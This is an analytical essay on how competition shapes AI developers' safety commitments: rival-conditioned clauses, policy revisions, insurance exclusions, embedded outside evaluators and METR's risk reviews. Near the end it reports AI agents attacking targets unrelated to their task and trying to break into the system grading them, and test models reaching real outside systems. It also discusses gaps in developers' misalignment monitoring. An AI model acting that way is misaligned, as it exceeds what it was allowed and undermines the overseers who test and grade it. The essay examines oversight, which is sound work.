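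Insurance exclusions leave companies to bear more of the cost of accidents, which gives them a reason to test their agents. But a blanket exclusion applies equally to careful and careless companies, unlike the risk-based premiums in the earlier example of two firms.

Despite the exclusions, cyber or property policies may still cover some losses involving AI, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that cyber insurers are revising their policies because agents make it harder to define a hack. Start-ups have also begun to sell separate AI insurance.

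PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* cites an estimate that the office's forms are the basis for about 82% of US property and casualty policies. Each insurer decides whether to add the AI exclusion, so this figure doesn't measure how many policies exclude AI. A lawyer quoted by Insurance News expected the 2026 renewals to give the first real indication of how widely insurers would use the exclusion. Even wide use would not clearly show that agents are dangerous, since insurers may exclude a risk because they cannot yet price it or because other insurers have excluded it.

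## Safety commitments among AI developers

The surveys of companies that use AI agents do not clearly show whether copying rivals weakens oversight. The evidence about model developers is more direct, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both stated in writing how their safeguards depend on what other developers do.

### Clauses about rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is its policy for preventing its models from causing severe harm, such as by helping someone make biological weapons. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing a model that reaches "High" capability in any area the policy covers. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) announced that OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

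Before loosening its safeguards in response to another developer's careless release, OpenAI would have to confirm rigorously that the release had happened. It would also have to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI reasons that such a release raises the risk to the world whatever OpenAI does, which limits how much good its own safeguards can do.

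The clause drew criticism, according to Fortune (2025). One danger is that the least careful developer sets the standard for everyone. The condition about staying more protective limits this danger. If every developer had the same clause and kept to it, safeguards could fall towards the level of the least careful developer but not below it.

How much risk weaker safeguards would add depends on the kind of harm. Suppose a rival's unprotected model gives criminals a 10% chance of carrying out a major attack this year. If OpenAI's model offers the same help, removing its safeguards adds little risk, because the criminals can already get that help from the rival's model. Now suppose the danger is a model acting against its developer's wishes, and each unprotected model has an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster. A second unprotected model then raises the risk from 10% to 19%. OpenAI's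 condition about overall risk should rule out relaxing its safeguards in the second case, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when the third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped a commitment to pause development if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic had made that commitment in the first version, published in September 2023. The new version describes a collective action problem in which the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

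Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in a post about the new version. It said its tests were often inconclusive about whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. It added that governments had moved slowly and that some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Elsewhere the company cited competition more directly. Semafor quotes an executive who said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", and Firstpost reports a company statement that cited "heightened competition".

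The commentator Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think the company broke its word. Some concluded that no developer's safety commitments are worth anything. Anthropic had always described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a living document. But a promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the developer, and it was foreseeable in 2023 that competitors might not pause.

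### Herding, rivalry or lost leverage

Rivalry explains both companies' actions better than a cascade does, and their statements support this explanation. Neither company argued that safeguards must be unnecessary because rivals do without them. Anthropic also acted on a forecast of what rivals would do instead of following an example they had set.

Anthropic's stated reason is that a developer that pauses alone can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models or influence the industry. This could be true, but a company that only wanted to keep selling its products would have reason to make the same argument. What Anthropic promises to do if its rivals are careful is better evidence of its motives.

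In an appendix to its 2026 policy, Anthropic sets out when it will delay development and deployment. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparably capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models have contained the risk, it will delay if necessary to match their safety measures. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

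A conditional promise to test can work better than an unconditional one. In the earlier dilemma between two firms launching agents, a firm still skipped its tests when its rival promised to test regardless. If the rival instead promises to test only if the firm does, the firm earns 49 by testing and 40 by skipping, so it tests. This works only if each firm can see what the other is doing and believes the promise.

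Anthropic's version is weaker than this because it requires good conduct from all the relevant competitors. Suppose there are five competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of containing the risk. The chance that all five do so is 33%, and Anthropic would still need strong evidence that they had. One careless developer could free Anthropic from its promise to delay, just as one careless release could let OpenAI relax its safeguards. Anthropic does list other safety measures that it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do.

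### How safety frameworks spread

Developers have also copied one another's precautions. Within a few months of Anthropic's first safety policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks. Anthropic credits its own example for this, and some companies later introduced filters similar to Anthropic's to guard against biological weapons. But the timing alone does not prove imitation, since all three developers had the same worries about their models at the same time.

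In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes one way good practices spread (Amodei, 2026). He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls the result a "Race to the Top".

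If Amodei is right, companies copy these practices more to compete for staff than because they are learning from others. The companies that candidates rejected have discovered that the practice attracts recruits, but not that it makes models safer. They would have more reason to copy what candidates can see, such as a published policy, than the expensive work behind it. Amodei is also describing his own company's success, and he names neither the practices nor the companies.

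California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers of the most advanced models to publish frameworks for catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices line up with the Californian and European rules. Developers may have first adopted such frameworks by imitating one another (mimetic isomorphism), but they now do so partly because the law requires it (coercive isomorphism). If a rival abandons its framework, a developer subject to these rules can no longer do the same, though it may still be able to weaken its framework's contents.

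### Outside evaluators move in

The clearest case of one developer following another came in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would match the commitment, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.

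The two companies carried out their promises differently. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI models. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced four organisations with narrower tasks.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
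| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Embedded evaluators | METR | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Limited to an agreed scope |
| Length | Meant to be ongoing | Four months for Apollo Research, six weeks for Transluce |
| Control over publication | No veto, but some redactions | Redactions and requests for delay |

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to OpenAI employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work,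 that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme but judged that it fell short of Altman's promise to match Anthropic. He noted that OpenAI did not mention this promise and instead presented the programme as meeting the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent evaluators.

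Imitation explains Altman's promise better than it explains the programme. The government was asking for something similar, and both companies were responding to an incident that summer in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI, like Anthropic, Google and Meta, had also already given an outside organisation, METR, access to its most capable internal models for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

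Gyges (2026) criticizes the original arrangement in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR acknowledges the ties. It also lacks the legal powers of a bank supervisor, to which Amodei compares it. If other developers copy Anthropic's arrangement, they will copy these weaknesses.

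### Testing time, staff and release dates

A company can adopt a safety framework symbolically, as companies have done with other management practices. If an AI developer's framework is more than symbolic, it should sometimes cause the developer to test for longer, employ more safety staff or postpone a model's release.

The record on testing time is discouraging. According to The Decoder, OpenAI published its revised framework shortly after reports that it had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. That month METR complained that it had relatively little time to test two new OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, according to a summary of TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. OpenAI denied compromising on safety. The framework introduced more automated tests so that evaluation could keep up with more frequent releases. These tests may save time without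 missing much, but they also make it easier to keep to a fast schedule.

Anthropic has changed its requirements as well. In October 2024 it extended the maximum interval between comprehensive assessments from three months to six, because three months had left its teams too little time to improve their methods. On 14 May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its next level of security had to withstand, and it activated that level the same month. It argued that such insiders mattered little to the risks in question. That may be correct, but a developer that writes its own standard can meet it by changing either its safeguards or the standard. Anthropic lists four versions of its policy that took effect between 24 February and 26 May 2026, as many as in the previous two and a half years.

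According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists. Even if OpenAI did disband the team, the number of people working on safety may not have fallen, because OpenAI could have moved the team's members to safety work elsewhere in the company.

The best evidence that a framework can affect development comes from OpenAI's model Astra. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. By September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra had reached that level, and its *Path to Astra* stated that this required stronger safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring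 uses about 20% more computing power. OpenAI also says it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security.

These measures are expensive, so they are not merely symbolic. The framework's contribution is harder to judge, because the Hugging Face incident happened at about the same time and might have led to a pause anyway. Anthropic likewise says its policy pushed it to develop better filters against chemical and biological weapons. It also says the costs were reasonable, so this example does not show whether it would have kept to the policy if they had been high.

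### What METR found

METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined part of the company's August report, on whether its models might cause a catastrophe by acting against its intentions. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call this risk low as of July, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of the company's safeguards and training.

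Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If limited capability is the main protection, that protection will weaken as the models improve, and a competitor that copied Anthropic's safeguards would copy the less important part of what had kept the risk low.

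This review came out five days after Anthropic announced its embedded evaluators, but METR wrote it under older terms. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it redacted nothing.

METR had much more access for two documents it published on 5 November. In one of them, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic had described this ambiguity in February. A commitment to act at a threshold is weak if the developer can reasonably doubt whether its models have reached that threshold.

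The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows a different difficulty. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other developers advance faster. Rivalry therefore limits what the public and other developers can learn, even from an evaluator with unusual access. Competitors can see that Anthropic went ahead and that METR judged the risk, but they cannot see most of that evidence, like insurers that see one another's decisions without the trial results.

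Outside access can still improve safety directly. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A developer can fix such flaws without publishing them.

### When models left their test environments

In 2026, models from several developers entered real outside systems during testing. According to Amodei, a group of OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system grading them. He wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry.

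Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases involving its Claude models. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. The same outside partner had built all four tests, so the cases may reflect a single weakness.

Anthropic does not name haste as a cause. A team in a hurry is more likely to misconfigure a test, but people also make such mistakes when they have time. To show that haste was a cause, an investigator would need evidence that someone skipped or shortened a check to meet a deadline. OpenAI's later pause does not show this, because a company may stop work to look for a fault whatever caused it.

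The evidence of slow detection is better. One of the four incidents dates from January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August. Its first search, of about 141,000 test transcripts, had missed it. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, examined 9.2 million of them more closely and found nothing else as serious. More thorough monitoring from the start could have caught the first incident months earlier, but the delay could reflect misplaced trust in the test environment as easily as pressure from rivals.

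More testing before release would not necessarily have prevented the Hugging Face incident. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the incident arose long before there was a final model to test. If speed was to blame, it was the speed of internal development, which a release date does not reveal. Incident counts are also a poor way to compare developers' caution, because a developer that never tests its models' hacking abilities will have no incidents from such tests.

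### Requests for common rules

Both companies now want rules that would also bind their rivals. Amodei has proposed a law with speed limits on AI that improves itself, and he wants an exemption from US competition law so companies can coordinate. OpenAI has proposed that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models reach an agreed level of capability, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI argues that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind, and says its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. The proposal does not specify the first threshold or how developers would show that their safeguards are adequate.

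If the developers were only herding, credible assurance that the others were being careful might be enough to make each of them careful. Their requests for binding rules suggest that they expect to be tempted to move faster even with that assurance, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Large developers might also benefit from rules that smaller competitors would find expensive to follow. Amodei notes that critics have accused Anthropic of wanting regulation for such reasons, and Anthropic's 2026 policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens.
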